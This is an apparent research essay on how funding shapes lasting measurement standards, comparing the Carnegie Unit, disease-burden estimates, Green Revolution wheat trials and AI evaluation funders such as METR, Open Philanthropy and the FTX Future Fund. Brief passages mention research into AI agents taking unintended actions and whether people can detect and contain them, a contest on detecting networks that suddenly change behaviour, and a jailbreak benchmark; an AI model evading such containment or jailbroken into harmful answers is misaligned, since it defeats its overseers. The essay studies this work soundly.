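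Researchers can still check the study against itself, because each edition recalculates its estimates for every year back to at least 1990. Zavalis, Pezzullo and Ioannidis (2026) compared eight editions in *Instability of Global Burden of Disease Estimates of Deaths and Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*. The deaths attributed to diets high in red meat ranged from 25,000 to 896,000 a year. About a third of the 2021 edition's estimates for dietary risks fell outside the 2019 edition's 95% uncertainty intervals for the same quantities. Zavalis and colleagues attribute most of this variation to changes in methods and data, because eating habits and their effects on health do not change that fast. Estimates for metabolic risks, such as high blood pressure, were much steadier.

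Recalculating past estimates also makes the standard easier to keep. A user who wants to compare 1990 with 2023 can take both figures from the newest edition, so IHME can change its methods and the two years remain comparable. METR likewise re-estimated older models when it revised its time horizon in 2026. In both cases, the organisation took on work that would otherwise have discouraged users from accepting a new method.

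Reformers have had the most success with disclosure. In 2016, WHO, IHME and others agreed on a checklist called GATHER, which sets out what anyone publishing health estimates should report about data and methods. IHME has since catalogued its data sources and released code. Mathers saw this as a considerable improvement, but wrote in 2020 that full replication was still impossible in practice, partly because IHME did not usually share the processed data that went into its models.

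Reforms that would move money or control have made less progress. Shiffman and Shawar wanted more producers of estimates and equally strong support for national information systems. In June 2026 Abdi and colleagues called for investment to shift from international modelling to countries' own records, and for people in poorer countries to help set the disability weights. Two months later the Gates Foundation gave IHME another $540.2 million over ten years. The gift was the largest in the University of Washington's history, according to *Gates Foundation gives $540 million to UW health institute* (Bishop, 2026), and came as other global health funding was falling sharply. IHME will use the money to expand the study from roughly 925 locations to nearly 5,000.

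The new grant is worth about $54 million a year, five times the founding grant's annual rate, not adjusted for inflation. Global health is a poor test of whether early money alone can keep a standard in use, because the funding has never stopped. The Carnegie Unit is a better test because its original funder stopped rewarding colleges for using it and came to oppose it. Colleges continued to use it anyway.

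### Why AI benchmarks wear out

An AI benchmark becomes less informative as models improve, whereas an hour of class was as long in 2020 as it was in 1931. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar, game-like environments. People could solve all the environments, but the best AI models scored under 1%. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that by November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79%.

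AI progressed so fast that nobody had time to build much around the early scores. That speed explains the turnover of benchmarks more simply than a preference among developers or funders for new ones, and the explanation applies equally to benchmarks that philanthropists, companies and universities paid for.

Quality problems have not had the same effect. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half used a contested definition of what they measured or gave no definition, and almost half came with no justification or evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. Branford and Kraft, who strongly criticise benchmarking, think developers still rely on it because it is built into how they work and because nobody has yet found a better alternative. Here too, developers would keep using benchmarks whether the cause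 was usefulness or lock-in.

The benchmark RealToxicityPrompts may soon show how users respond when a test stops working for a different reason, because the outside service that scores it is due to close. The benchmark has a model complete the beginnings of sentences from the web, and the service, Perspective API, rates how toxic each completion is. Branford and Kraft describe this as the accepted standard for measuring toxicity, despite its known biases, and note that larger suites of tests include it.

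The sentence beginnings will still exist, and researchers could score the completions with another program, but the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones. If Perspective gave a completion 0.55 and its replacement gives it 0.45, a test that counts everything above 0.5 as toxic will record an improvement even though the model's words are the same. Researchers could restore the comparison by scoring the old completions again, but only if they had saved the completions and not just the final percentage.

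If users rescore old completions, past results matter to them more than OpenAI's quick exit from two coding benchmarks suggested. If they move to a new toxicity test instead, then even an accepted standard in AI is easy to replace. In either case, the immediate cause of the change will be the closure of a service that other people's measurements happened to depend on. The benchmark's users could not have prevented that closure by choosing a more generous early funder.

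### Software, report formats and laws

The software that runs the tests could outlast the tests themselves. In Inspect, the UK institute's free program, a test consists of a set of tasks, a solver that determines how the model works on them, and a scorer that grades the results. A tester can therefore replace worn-out tasks and keep the rest. Shared software also matters for comparing scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with one setup and 100% with another adapted for OpenAI's models, so when two laboratories use different setups, a gap between their scores may reflect their software as much as their models.

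Inspect has been public only since 2024, so its survival so far is little evidence of whether it can be replaced. METR switched from its own testing software to Inspect, so even a heavily invested user can change programs. Inspect may be harder to leave because many more organisations now write tests for it. But it is free and open, so a successor could be built to read the same files.

Report formats have a better record in the older cases. School transcripts have barely changed in ninety years. WHO and IHME both accepted the GATHER checklist while they disagreed about how many people malaria killed, because it requires them to disclose their methods but not to change them. A similar template for system cards could have fields for the software, number of attempts and model version behind each score, whichever benchmark a developer used. Developers would have little reason to abandon the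 template when a benchmark stopped being useful.

System cards may already work a little like this. OpenAI asked for new coding benchmarks after it gave up on two old ones, which suggests that it expects to keep reporting a coding score even if the test changes. If so, a funder who wants lasting influence might achieve more by getting a new category added to system cards than by paying for the first test in that category. This is conjecture, since developers have used system cards for only a few years and can change them at any time.

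Laws tend to last longer than software, but the AI rules passed so far mostly refer to kinds of testing instead of particular tests. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This protects the practice of testing but still allows individual benchmarks to be replaced. A law that named a benchmark would soon have become outdated. If legislators had set a threshold of 50% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, when no model could reach 1%, at least two models would have passed it by November.

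### Which is hardest to replace

The three cases differ in what holds the standard in place, and also in which parts of it have changed.

| Standard | What mainly holds it in place | What has changed | What has stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Unit | Financial aid, pay, contracts and calendars that depend on hours | Some states and programmes measure competence instead | Hours as the main measure since 1906 |
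| Burden-of-disease estimates | Demand for comparable figures, continued Gates funding, IHME's data and staff | The leading organisation, the disability weights and many of the estimates | The DALY since 1993 |
| AI benchmarks | Low cost, ease of comparison and the lack of an agreed alternative | Individual benchmarks, often within a year or two | Fixed tasks with a scoring rule |

Individual benchmarks are the easiest to replace. Organisations are harder, but a rival with enough money can displace them. WHO had a constitutional mandate, a working team and the support of governments, and it still lost its lead to IHME, an institute with a large grant. WHO kept some of its role because governments still wanted figures from a body that answers to them. IHME would also be difficult to displace, since a challenger would need hundreds of skilled staff, access to confidential data and a funder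 willing to match Gates for years.

METR and the other leading AI evaluators are in a weaker position than IHME because their most valuable asset is access to unreleased models, which developers can give to someone else. They also have experienced staff, who are scarce, and have shown that they can change methods, so an evaluator could outlast every benchmark it has built. But it could still lose its place quickly if developers stopped giving it access.

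General methods have been the hardest to replace. The DALY outlasted its ties to the first two institutions that hosted it, and the Carnegie Unit is still in use even though the foundation that spread it no longer favors it. This is partly a matter of definition, because a broad category nearly always lasts longer than its members. "Benchmarking" covers everything from multiple-choice questions to week-long programming tasks, so it can survive almost any change in testing. But the Carnegie Unit is much more specific, so breadth cannot explain why it has lasted 120 years.

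A standard can become hard to replace when its users' other commitments depend on it. Once governments paid student aid by the credit hour and schools wrote teachers' contracts around it, changing the measure meant changing arrangements that had nothing to do with measuring learning. This is good evidence that early money can have lasting effects, though the money only started the process. Governments, colleges and schools did most to make the unit hard to leave, much as the view that institutions set the standard would predict.

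AI benchmarks do not have that kind of protection yet, but they could gain it if insurers set premiums by test scores or customers wrote minimum scores into contracts. Developers would then need the agreement of people outside AI research to change how they test their models, and those people might care more about having a familiar number than about what it measures.

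## Whether rival methods were crowded out: the Green Revolution and AI evaluation

Educators have never agreed on a better measure of schooling than the Carnegie Unit, so its long life does not prove that it kept one out. Wheat breeding is a more useful case because breeders already had another way of judging varieties when American foundations began breeding wheat abroad in the 1940s, and some breeders kept using it. Trials from the 1960s also compared the foundations' wheat with a local variety on good and poor land.

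### How the foundations' programmes judged wheat

Early in the twentieth century, most plant breeders selected crops in the places where farmers would grow them. *Narratives around Wide Adaptation in International Wheat Research, 1960–1970* (Baranski, 2022) reports that the Rockefeller Foundation's programme in Colombia still called this rule axiomatic in a 1954 report. Norman Borlaug, who ran the foundation's wheat research in Mexico, did more than anyone to overturn it. Around 1945, he began growing alternate generations of wheat at two sites to produce new varieties faster. One site was irrigated and near sea level in the north, and the other was high and rainy, near Mexico City. The plants that did well at both turned out to be insensitive to day length, so they could grow at many latitudes.

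Breeders call a variety widely adapted if it yields well in many different environments. To measure this, Borlaug sent the same varieties to many countries and compared their average yields. His first international trial, in 1960, covered 24 varieties and 20 locations. A Colombian variety, Nariño 59, had the highest average across the 18 locations that reported results, but it came first at only three of them. An average is a good guide for a foundation that wants to help many countries with a few kinds of seed, but it is less useful to a farmer, who needs the variety that yields best on one farm.

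By the mid-1950s Borlaug also tested new wheat varieties only on highly fertile soil. A 1969 review found that the programme's experimental wheat plots received 160 pounds of nitrogen per acre, or about 179 kilograms per hectare. In the mid-1960s Belgian farmers used an average of 158 kilograms per hectare across all their crops, and Indian farmers used 3.3.

Borlaug had sensible reasons for selecting varieties on fertilised soil. On poor soil, varieties tend to yield about the same, and any differences may come from uneven soil. Fertiliser evens out the soil, so the remaining differences are mostly genetic. Borlaug also expected fertiliser to become cheap soon, and a new variety took about ten years to breed, so a breeder who selected for present conditions might finish with a variety that the better farmers no longer wanted.

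The Rockefeller Foundation at first declined to support Borlaug's work in the irrigated north, because it had set up the programme to help peasant farmers and the northern farmers were richer. By 1957 the programme's varieties covered 90% of Mexico's wheat land. The foundation committed to wide adaptation only after Borlaug's results, so this is a poor example of a funder imposing its own preference on researchers.

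### How wide adaptation reached India

The Indian government invited Borlaug to advise on wheat research in 1963. The following year, he recommended concentrating on varieties for irrigated land for the next five to seven years (Baranski 2015, *The Wide Adaptation of Green Revolution Wheat*). India launched a national wheat programme in 1965 with one of Borlaug's colleagues as joint coordinator. The programme's leading research stations were in New Delhi and the mostly irrigated northwest. Wide adaptation suited this arrangement, because those running a central programme could argue that its varieties would serve the whole country.

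In 1967 a programme committee decided that one series of trials would use a single nitrogen rate of 135 kilograms per hectare. Average use on Indian cropland ranged from 3.7 to 8.2 kilograms per hectare between 1965 and 1970.

To see what such conditions could hide, Baranski reanalysed Indian trials from 1964 to 1966. She compared Lerma Rojo 64, a Mexican variety that Borlaug praised for its wide adaptation, with C306, a tall Indian variety. The table gives yields in quintals (100 kilograms) per hectare. The last column, calculated from her figures, is for a region where a third of the land is irrigated, roughly the share in India's wheat areas at the time.

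| Variety | Irrigated trials | Rainfed trials | All trials | One-third irrigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lerma Rojo 64 | 29.6 | 21.1 | 27.2 | 23.9 |
| C306 | 28.9 | 23.6 | 27.5 | 25.4 |

A breeder would pick Lerma Rojo after testing only on irrigated land, but C306 after testing only on rainfed land. By average yield, Lerma Rojo is the better choice only where more than about 78% of the land is irrigated. The overall averages imply that nearly three-quarters of the trial results came from irrigated fields. That share was reasonable for the northwest, where the trials took place, but not for the country as a whole.

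These differences are small. The two varieties did about equally well under irrigation, and chance alone would produce a rainfed gap this large about 9% of the time. Lerma Rojo might also have done better than the other variety with more fertiliser. Even so, the figures do not support Borlaug's claim that the Mexican varieties would also do better than local ones on poor land.

Indian scientists noticed this at the time. S. M. Gandhi, a breeder in dry Rajasthan, reported in 1967 that tall varieties, including C306, had yielded most in rainfed trials. The same year, scientists left the Mexican varieties out of trials in the southern peninsula because Indian ones did consistently better there. When a colleague objected that dwarf wheat would succeed with "proper agronomy", Y. M. Upadhyaya, who worked in central India, answered that farmers could not provide it. The Ford Foundation's W. David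 Hopper had already warned Borlaug that India's economic planners were asking why scarce fertiliser should go mainly to the Mexican varieties.

India adopted the new wheat under great pressure. The monsoon failed in 1965, the country fought a war with Pakistan, and President Lyndon Johnson held back American food aid to push the government towards fertiliser-intensive farming. In 1966 India imported 18,000 tons of Mexican wheat seed. The foundations supplied the seed and the testing method, but governments decided how fast both would spread. This fits the view that those in power set the standard.

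### Did local testing lose out?

The clearest example of a breeder giving up a rival method comes from Iraq. C. L. Pan, who worked there for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, left his trial plots unfertilised because local farmers used no fertiliser. After Borlaug's colleague Charles Krull visited in 1966, Pan wrote that he was prepared to run future trials under the best conditions for the plant. But he still insisted that Iraq's rainfed north needed its own drought-resistant wheat. Krull persuaded him with arguments and trial data, so Pan may have changed his method because Krull's was more useful, at least for fertiliser.

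Keith Finlay, an Australian breeder, had a more ambitious alternative, a way to measure adaptation that he published with the statistician Graham Wilkinson in 1963. They plotted a variety's yield at each site against the average yield of all varieties there and fitted a line. A variety with a slope above 1 gains more than average from good conditions, and one with a slope below 1 loses less than average in bad ones. In Baranski's rainfed data, Lerma Rojo has a slope of 1.07 and C306 has a slope of 0.91, a difference that average yields don't show.

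The Rockefeller Foundation rejected Finlay's proposal to study adaptation with its scientists in 1964. Two years later he told Borlaug that wide adaptation was one of the programme's strong points and possibly its weakest, because selecting for it discarded plants that would excel in one environment. He suggested breeding separately for irrigated and rainfed land. Borlaug's research centre hired him anyway in 1968, and Baranski reports that breeders still use descendants of his statistical method. The method therefore survived the foundation's refusal, but his proposal for separate breeding was less successful, since the centre still uses Borlaug's alternating sites to select for wide adaptation.

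The programme's defenders can point to large gains. According to the Ford School's *Borlaug Wheat and the Green Revolution*, Indian wheat yields grew by 2.6% a year from 1968 to 1985, or about 55% in total. World cereal production rose by 174% between 1950 and 1990 while population rose by 110%, so grain per person rose by about 30%. New seed accounts for only part of these gains, because farmers also used more fertiliser and irrigation, and India guaranteed a minimum price for wheat.

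Borlaug's trials also produced some evidence against the complaint about poor land. In the first two years of a trial that began in 1962, five Mexican varieties had the highest average yields, and they were among the best even without fertiliser or irrigation. Baranski, who reports this, warns that the trials included only a few local varieties for comparison and that trial plots usually get better care than farms. A contributor to *Agricultural Research for the Public Good*, a debate about her work in Issues in Science and Technology, rightly replies that wide adaptation exceeded all expectations in environments that favoured the new wheat, which Baranski does not dispute.

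Money could do little when the crop did not suit the method, as happened with maize. *Why Wheat?* (Baranski, 2016) recounts that the Rockefeller Foundation started most of its foreign programmes with maize and added wheat a few years later. But maize had to be bred for each climate, and the foundation's hybrids did poorly in both Mexico and India. The foundation had the same ambition for both crops but succeeded with wheat, which happened to grow well across different climates.

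The foundations' programme therefore deserves credit for raising production on good land and some blame for neglecting rainfed areas. In the 1960s, someone had the data and a feasible proposal for those areas. Critics who claim that a method was crowded out can't usually show that much. But nobody has shown that India would have grown more food in the crisis years by following the proposal.

### Exclusion without a dominant funder

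A research system can also shut out an approach when no single donor is in charge. In *How agricultural research systems shape a technological regime that develops genetic engineering* (2009), Vanloqueren and Baret asked why genetic engineering attracted much more research money than agroecology, the design of farms around ecological relationships between plants, animals and soil. They interviewed scientists and others in five food industries in Belgium and Argentina and studied policy documents and earlier research.

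Part of their answer is that researchers usually assess an innovation by its direct, short-term effects, such as the gross yield of one crop. A field that combines wheat with poplar trees may look poor on that measure, although one hectare can produce as much grain and wood as 1.3 hectares of separate crops. The combined field also stores carbon and improves the soil, which yield trials don't measure.

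Field research is also at a disadvantage because it takes more time and land. Laboratory researchers can check within days whether a new gene has entered a plant, while a trial of wheat grown among walnut trees takes years to give publishable results. Researchers needed more than 3,000 hectares of Chinese rice fields to show that mixing varieties reduced disease. Short grants and universities that reward frequent publication therefore favor laboratory work. Companies prefer products they can patent, and they can seldom patent a way of arranging trees.

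Some of the neglected methods clearly worked. Farmers in East Germany sowed mixtures of barley varieties on 350,000 hectares between 1984 and 1990 and cut their use of fungicide by 80%. But Vanloqueren and Baret did not try to judge whether agroecology or genetic engineering was better overall, so they explain an imbalance without showing that it was a mistake. The causes they describe, such as patents, career incentives and public policy, could also have produced the same imbalance whoever funded the research first.

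A slow method can therefore be crowded out even if every funder likes it, which may also help explain why long trials are rare in AI evaluation.

### AI methods with little early money

A method of testing AI could have been crowded out only if people could have used it between 2022 and 2024. If it lacked trained staff, access to models or anything to study, a larger grant might have changed little.

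The evidence on whether uplift studies were crowded out is mixed. Industry and philanthropy both paid for the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, but Open Philanthropy's 2023 benchmark call excluded such studies, and its companion call for real-world research was small. METR found a shortage of trained staff, which suggests that more money would not have helped immediately, though the shortage may itself have resulted from early choices. The method is nevertheless spreading, with two substantial trials published in 2026.

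There is a stronger case that field studies of how people use AI were neglected. Economists and medical researchers have run randomised trials for decades, and a study of a product already on sale does not need early access from the developer. METR's trial with experienced programmers showed that an AI evaluation organisation could run one too. The small size of Open Philanthropy's companion call for proposals therefore looks like crowding out, unless Open Philanthropy received few good proposals.

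The main obstacle to collecting incident data is getting companies to disclose it. A foundation could have paid for a database, but it could not have compelled companies to report what went wrong, as a law can. Even the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not query the model involved. There was also less to record before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, because language models had far fewer users.

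Audits of company practice are growing fastest, and philanthropy had little to do with that growth. Developers opened their offices to evaluators in 2026 and now pay for some of the work, and Illinois now requires an annual audit. An early grant could have trained auditors, but they would not have had access to companies to audit.

### Twelve African projects

Tests for languages and settings outside rich countries can cost very little. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa from November 2022 to December 2025. A South African team collected more than 115,000 tweets in five languages to test whether models could recognise the feelings in them. It had no dedicated funding and relied on university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. In Uganda, Sunbird AI studied speech recognition with a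 Hewlett Foundation grant and about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips.

Adan and colleagues ask who decided what each project would test and how, and who controlled the money, computers and access to models. In three projects, African teams designed the work and had at least partial control of the resources. In five, they designed the work but either depended on resources that others controlled or ran no models. In the remaining four, outsiders controlled the resources and most or all of the design. For example, hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans for a study that researchers in Spain designed and analysed. The study ran on a single ordinary graphics card, so a lack of powerful computers did not prevent the African institutions from doing the analysis.

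Only the South African and Ugandan teams achieved what Adan and colleagues call high independence. As they acknowledge, this result follows partly from their definition, which counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also treat a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls, because a donor usually cannot withdraw it midway, while a company can cancel free credits. That is fair for a single project, but over ten years, a team that needs its grant renewed may have to please its donor as much as another team has to please a cloud provider.

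The standard method spread even to projects led by African researchers. The research community Masakhane translated two English benchmarks into six African languages for a test called Uhura, using free credits from OpenAI. Another of its benchmarks, AfroBench, covers 64 languages but adapts many tasks from English. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak in the language or that the task no longer works after translation. Benchmarks also suited the available funding, since computing credits came in short, separate awards. One project drew on five different sources.

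Kenya's government institute went further in a joint exercise with other countries in July 2025, writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation that brought local risks into the test. Singapore ran the tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring rules. The automatic scorers disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so they were least reliable in languages whose speakers had little say over the scoring. Poverty doesn't fully explain this division of work, because Canada also has no recorded role in running models in any of the three exercises the international network has published, though it may have preferred to specialise.

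The nearest thing to a crowded-out rival is a proposal by researchers at the Kenyan organisation Qhala. They criticised HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, for neglecting tropical diseases and relying on expert opinion where stronger evidence existed. They suggested a test based on clinical guidelines instead, but have not run one. Adan and colleagues could not tell whether the researchers had looked for money to build the test.

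Most of this work is better described as neglected than crowded out, because the projects needed only modest sums and a foundation could have paid for them without giving up its agent benchmarks. The projects have not yet led to lasting capacity. All twelve relied on temporary resources, and Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after the one in July 2025.

### The burden of proof

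Some campaigners for strict limits on AI think evaluation displaced work on legislation, which they consider more important than another kind of test. They believe a company that might endanger everyone should have to prove that its work is safe. Outside evaluators instead look for evidence of danger while development continues, which leaves the public to prove that a model is harmful. The campaigners add that such evidence matters only if a law forces companies to act on it, and that the money and talent that went into testing should have gone into passing that law.

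A made-up example shows why the burden of proof matters. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and a test detects 80% of the dangerous ones and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 900 safe ones and 20 dangerous ones will pass, so about 2.2% of those that pass are dangerous. Developers can release all 920 if the public has to prove danger, but they can release none based on this test if they have to show that the risk is below one in a thousand.

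So the rule for acting on a test's results, rather than the test itself, decides who bears the burden, and evaluators cannot write that rule. People who defend evaluation add that anyone who wants a new law has to persuade legislators anyway, and that legislators are more willing to require tests that already exist. American drug regulation developed this way, in stages. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe before they could sell it, and since 1962 they have also had to show that it works.

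The defenders are right that rules need workable tests, and the EU's AI Act and Illinois's audit law show that evaluation did not prevent legislation. Leicht pointed out that some funders of evaluators also supported policy groups, so evaluation and policy work were not simply competing for the same money. The campaigners have a stronger case about what happens after a test. Anthropic accepted the burden of making an argument when it wrote the risk report that METR criticised in May 2026, but it did so voluntarily, and METR could not make it act on the criticism.

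### The case against a single selection rule

*There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader argument about what a field loses when it judges nearly everything by benchmark scores, as machine learning has done since DARPA promoted the practice. It borrows the idea of exaptation from biology, where a trait that evolved for one purpose later serves another. For example, jaw bones in the ancestors of mammals became part of the middle ear. The paper argues that ideas can be reused in the same way, but only if someone preserves them while they look useless.

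One of their examples is backpropagation, the procedure for calculating how to adjust a neural network's connections after an error. Its core mathematics appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors in computers, which did not mention neural networks, so no AI benchmark could have rewarded it.

They think the danger is greater when measuring safety than when measuring ability. Whether a photograph contains a bird is a matter of fact, but people have to agree on what counts as safe or aligned before anyone can measure it. If researchers settle on a measure too early, they may improve their scores for years without making models safer. This is a good reason to be careful with tests of values, but it does not apply to all safety research. Whether a novice with a model can complete the steps of making a virus is a factual question, and the laboratory trial answered it for the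 models of 2025.

Lotfi and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that benchmarks have been enormously successful. They agree, but reply that benchmarks were used to select among ideas that earlier researchers had kept alive through decades of disfavour, and that success in measuring ability does not guarantee the same for safety. The second is that nobody can observe an idea that died, so the claimed loss is impossible to disprove. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential.

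The comparison justifies keeping some variety in methods, but it doesn't show how much to spend on it. The main examples of neglected methods all survived, and neural networks did so through long periods when the field favoured other approaches. This suggests either that ideas survive neglect more easily than the argument implies or that we remember only the ones that survived.

Their remedies would cost little to try. A conference could rank papers separately for originality and for benchmark performance, then accept the best from each list. A funder could choose partly by lottery among proposals that meet a basic standard of quality, so that reviewers with the same habits would not always reject the same kind of work. In AI evaluation, a lottery would also produce evidence that this debate lacks. If a funder drew some winners at random from equally good proposals for benchmarks, field studies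 and trials, it could later compare them with the losers to see how much its money had mattered.

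## What happens when funders multiply or withdraw

Without a lottery to assign grants at random, the best evidence on how much funders matter comes from cases where they suddenly withdraw. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, so did a foundation that had begun funding AI safety work that year. In early 2025 the US government stopped funding the Demographic and Health Surveys, which had collected health data in poorer countries for 40 years.

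The three views predict different results when a funder withdraws. If early money locks methods in, losing a funder should end a method that has few users and barely affect one that has many. If the more useful method wins, a useful one should find new money however many users it has. If developers and governments decide which methods become standard, a foundation's collapse should matter little and a government's withdrawal should matter a lot.

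### The collapse of FTX

The FTX Future Fund (2022) launched in late February 2022 and by the summer had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $20 million for AI. Its money for testing models went largely to contests. In one, entrants competed for $50,000 in prizes by trying to detect whether a neural network would suddenly change its behaviour under unknown conditions.

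The fund also put up the prize money for the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In one winning entry, the model has to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", but larger models are more likely to write "fonder". The contest closed about two weeks before FTX collapsed. Its organisers still awarded the last seven of its 11 prizes and promised to pay the winners. Open Philanthropy gave $49,500 to support the contest, though it is unclear whether this replaced money lost in the collapse.

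The Center for AI Safety's contest for new benchmarks, *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas*, did worse. It offered up to $500,000, also from the Future Fund, and was due to accept entries until August 2023. A commenter on the announcement, who had no part in the decision, later wrote that the centre had cancelled the contest and had probably lost the funding. In March 2024, 16 months after FTX collapsed, the centre opened a similar contest called SafeBench, with $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences. Dan Hendrycks was a judge for both contests, which defined alignment in the same words. The main difference was that SafeBench required a paper or source code, while the earlier contest accepted a short description of an idea.

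The benchmark contest returned with a new funder because its organiser still wanted to run it. This is more consistent with the view that useful ideas get funded than with lock-in, since the method had no users to keep it going. But the delay fell in the years when early funding should have mattered most. By March 2024, Open Philanthropy's call for agent benchmarks had already been open for four months.

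The new funder broadened the field a little. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* lists eight winners, including JailBreakV, which tests whether known tricks can make a model answer harmful requests. Open Philanthropy's 2023 call had excluded tests of that kind. But one of the three first prizes went to Cybench, which already had Open Philanthropy's money and official users, so the prize can't explain its adoption, although a list of its supporters would now include two foundations. All the winners were benchmarks, as the rules required.

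FTX's collapse also ended an unusual experiment in choosing grants. The Future Fund gave more than 100 people budgets of their own, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and let dozens of others recommend grants but not make them. It assigned people to these roles partly at random and planned to review the results in October 2022, a month before FTX failed. Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder, then invited applications from people who had never received their FTX grants or wanted to return the money to FTX's creditors (*Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*). This may have saved good projects, but it also made them depend on a funder that already dominated the field.

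### The end of American money for health surveys

The Demographic and Health Surveys ask households in many countries the same questions about child deaths, vaccination, contraception and other subjects. National governments carry out the surveys, while the American company ICF supplies the standard questionnaire and technical help and publishes the data for free. *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* (Jerving, 2026) reports that the Trump administration cancelled ICF's five-year, $236.8 million contract and abruptly halted more than two dozen surveys.

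The Gates Foundation stepped in that July with $39 million, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The Gates grant runs for 35 months, according to Abdel Ghany's (2026) *Written evidence* to a British parliamentary committee. Together the two gifts come to about $15 million a year, less than a third of the American contract's annual rate. ICF has cut its staff and stopped most of its training and research on methods.

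The questionnaire has not changed. ICF normally revises it every five years with advice from users around the world, then introduces the changes in every survey. ICF was starting the ninth revision at the end of 2024 but has since paused it. According to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026), Jacob Adetunji of the Gates Foundation said in May 2026 that the rescue had not yet dealt with questionnaire updates.

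None of the three views quite predicts this. Lock-in explains why users resist change, but here the people in charge of the questionnaire wanted to revise it and couldn't afford to. Some users also wanted changes. *In the wake of USAID cuts* (Abdel Ghany, Nur and colleagues, 2026) argues that countries should have more control over the content, and that many countries need data on adults past reproductive age, whom the surveys have mostly left out. When a standard's main funder leaves, the standard can become harder to change, because repeating old questions costs less than agreeing on new ones.

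The surveys may have survived because they are useful, because countries are locked into them, or both. In the least developed countries, they supply 57% of the data on deaths of children under five that the UN uses for its population estimates. This makes them very useful, but it also means a country that changed its questions could no longer compare its results with decades of earlier ones. The view that governments decide which surveys continue explains the number of surveys better than their content. The US government's decision stopped surveys within weeks, while countries that had never relied on US money continued without interruption, as PRB notes. Both groups of countries, however, kept the same questionnaire.

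The cut also exposed a weakness that users had overlooked while funding was steady. For about five months researchers could not request data for new projects, and some shared datasets without permission because they feared the archive would disappear. ICF kept the archive running at its own expense, and in May 2026 it formally asked for partners to host copies. Anyone can copy an AI benchmark whose tasks are public, but secret questions and records of past test runs are as vulnerable as that archive was.

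### METR's donors and its rules

METR has gained funders. Besides the Audacious Project, the source of its first large grant, METR now lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, pooled funds run by Longview and others, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from advising the EU's AI Office.

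METR has taken no money from AI companies, and it has tightened its rules on donations from their employees. It used to accept these donations if the donors were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier developer makes or directs. This must make hiring harder, because METR competes with developers for staff and has described fundraising as a limit on hiring. METR also still depends on developers for a significant amount of free use of their models in its evaluations, research and engineering.

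METR's methods changed as its donors multiplied. It first measured what AI agents can do, then started studying whether agents might take unintended actions and whether people could detect and contain them. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds a survey, observational evidence and economic modelling of how far AI has automated software engineering and AI research.

But the new donors probably did not choose these methods. METR's old tasks were becoming too easy at about the same time, and developers were starting to give it deeper access. METR explains that donations through its website are unrestricted, so those donors can't tie their money to a particular method. Inspect's larger number of users was reason enough for METR to switch to it, though the move might look like the influence of one donor, the UK institute. The new donations most likely allowed METR to hire more people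 and let them decide what to study.

### Where the new money goes

Much of the funding growth forecast for 2026 comes from the OpenAI Foundation, Longview and other funders that were small or absent in 2024. Some of this money comes from fortunes made in AI. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's success, and employees of several developers own very valuable shares.

The known recipients of evaluation funding so far are mostly established organisations. Coefficient Giving renewed its support for Epoch AI. Several of the funders with more to give in 2026, including Longview, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, already support METR. The OpenAI Foundation had still not published its choices in November, and they could change this pattern. Money for an established organisation can still pay for new methods, as it seems to have done at METR, but it is less likely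 to help someone with an unfamiliar method and no organisation.

Limited staff time gives funders a reason to prefer organisations they know. The FTX Future Fund received over 1,700 applications to its open call, funded 69, and concluded that its other activities produced more than twice as much value for the time spent. Grants that its own staff found averaged $2.9 million, while those made by people with delegated budgets averaged about $185,000. If a funder's budget triples but its staff doesn't grow, it has to make bigger grants, and it could responsibly give $3 million to few untested teams.

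Matching arrangements strengthen this preference. Open Philanthropy explained in 2025 that many of its top grantees wanted only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. An extra dollar from another donor could therefore allow Good Ventures to give about one dollar more. This gives new donors a good reason to support an organisation that Good Ventures already likes, since each dollar they give could bring it about two. The organisation then has more funders, and the same methods get more money.

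### When several funders act as one

The Future Fund was a new source of money, and it hoped its open call, a new way of inviting proposals, would attract founders from outside its usual circles. It was disappointed to reach much the same people, since most of the applications that interested it came from those who already worked on its priorities or belonged to the effective altruism community.

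Funders also share the people who judge proposals, so adding a donor doesn't always add a new opinion about what to fund. In the second half of 2023, six recommenders advised both the donor Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023). Paul Christiano was a judge for the cancelled benchmark contest that the Future Fund was paying for, and a year later he commented on Open Philanthropy's draft call. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, reviewed entries for the Inverse Scaling Prize and commented on the same draft. Open Philanthropy itself advised more than 20 other donors by late 2025. This overlap isn't improper, since few people knew enough about testing frontier models to be useful reviewers.

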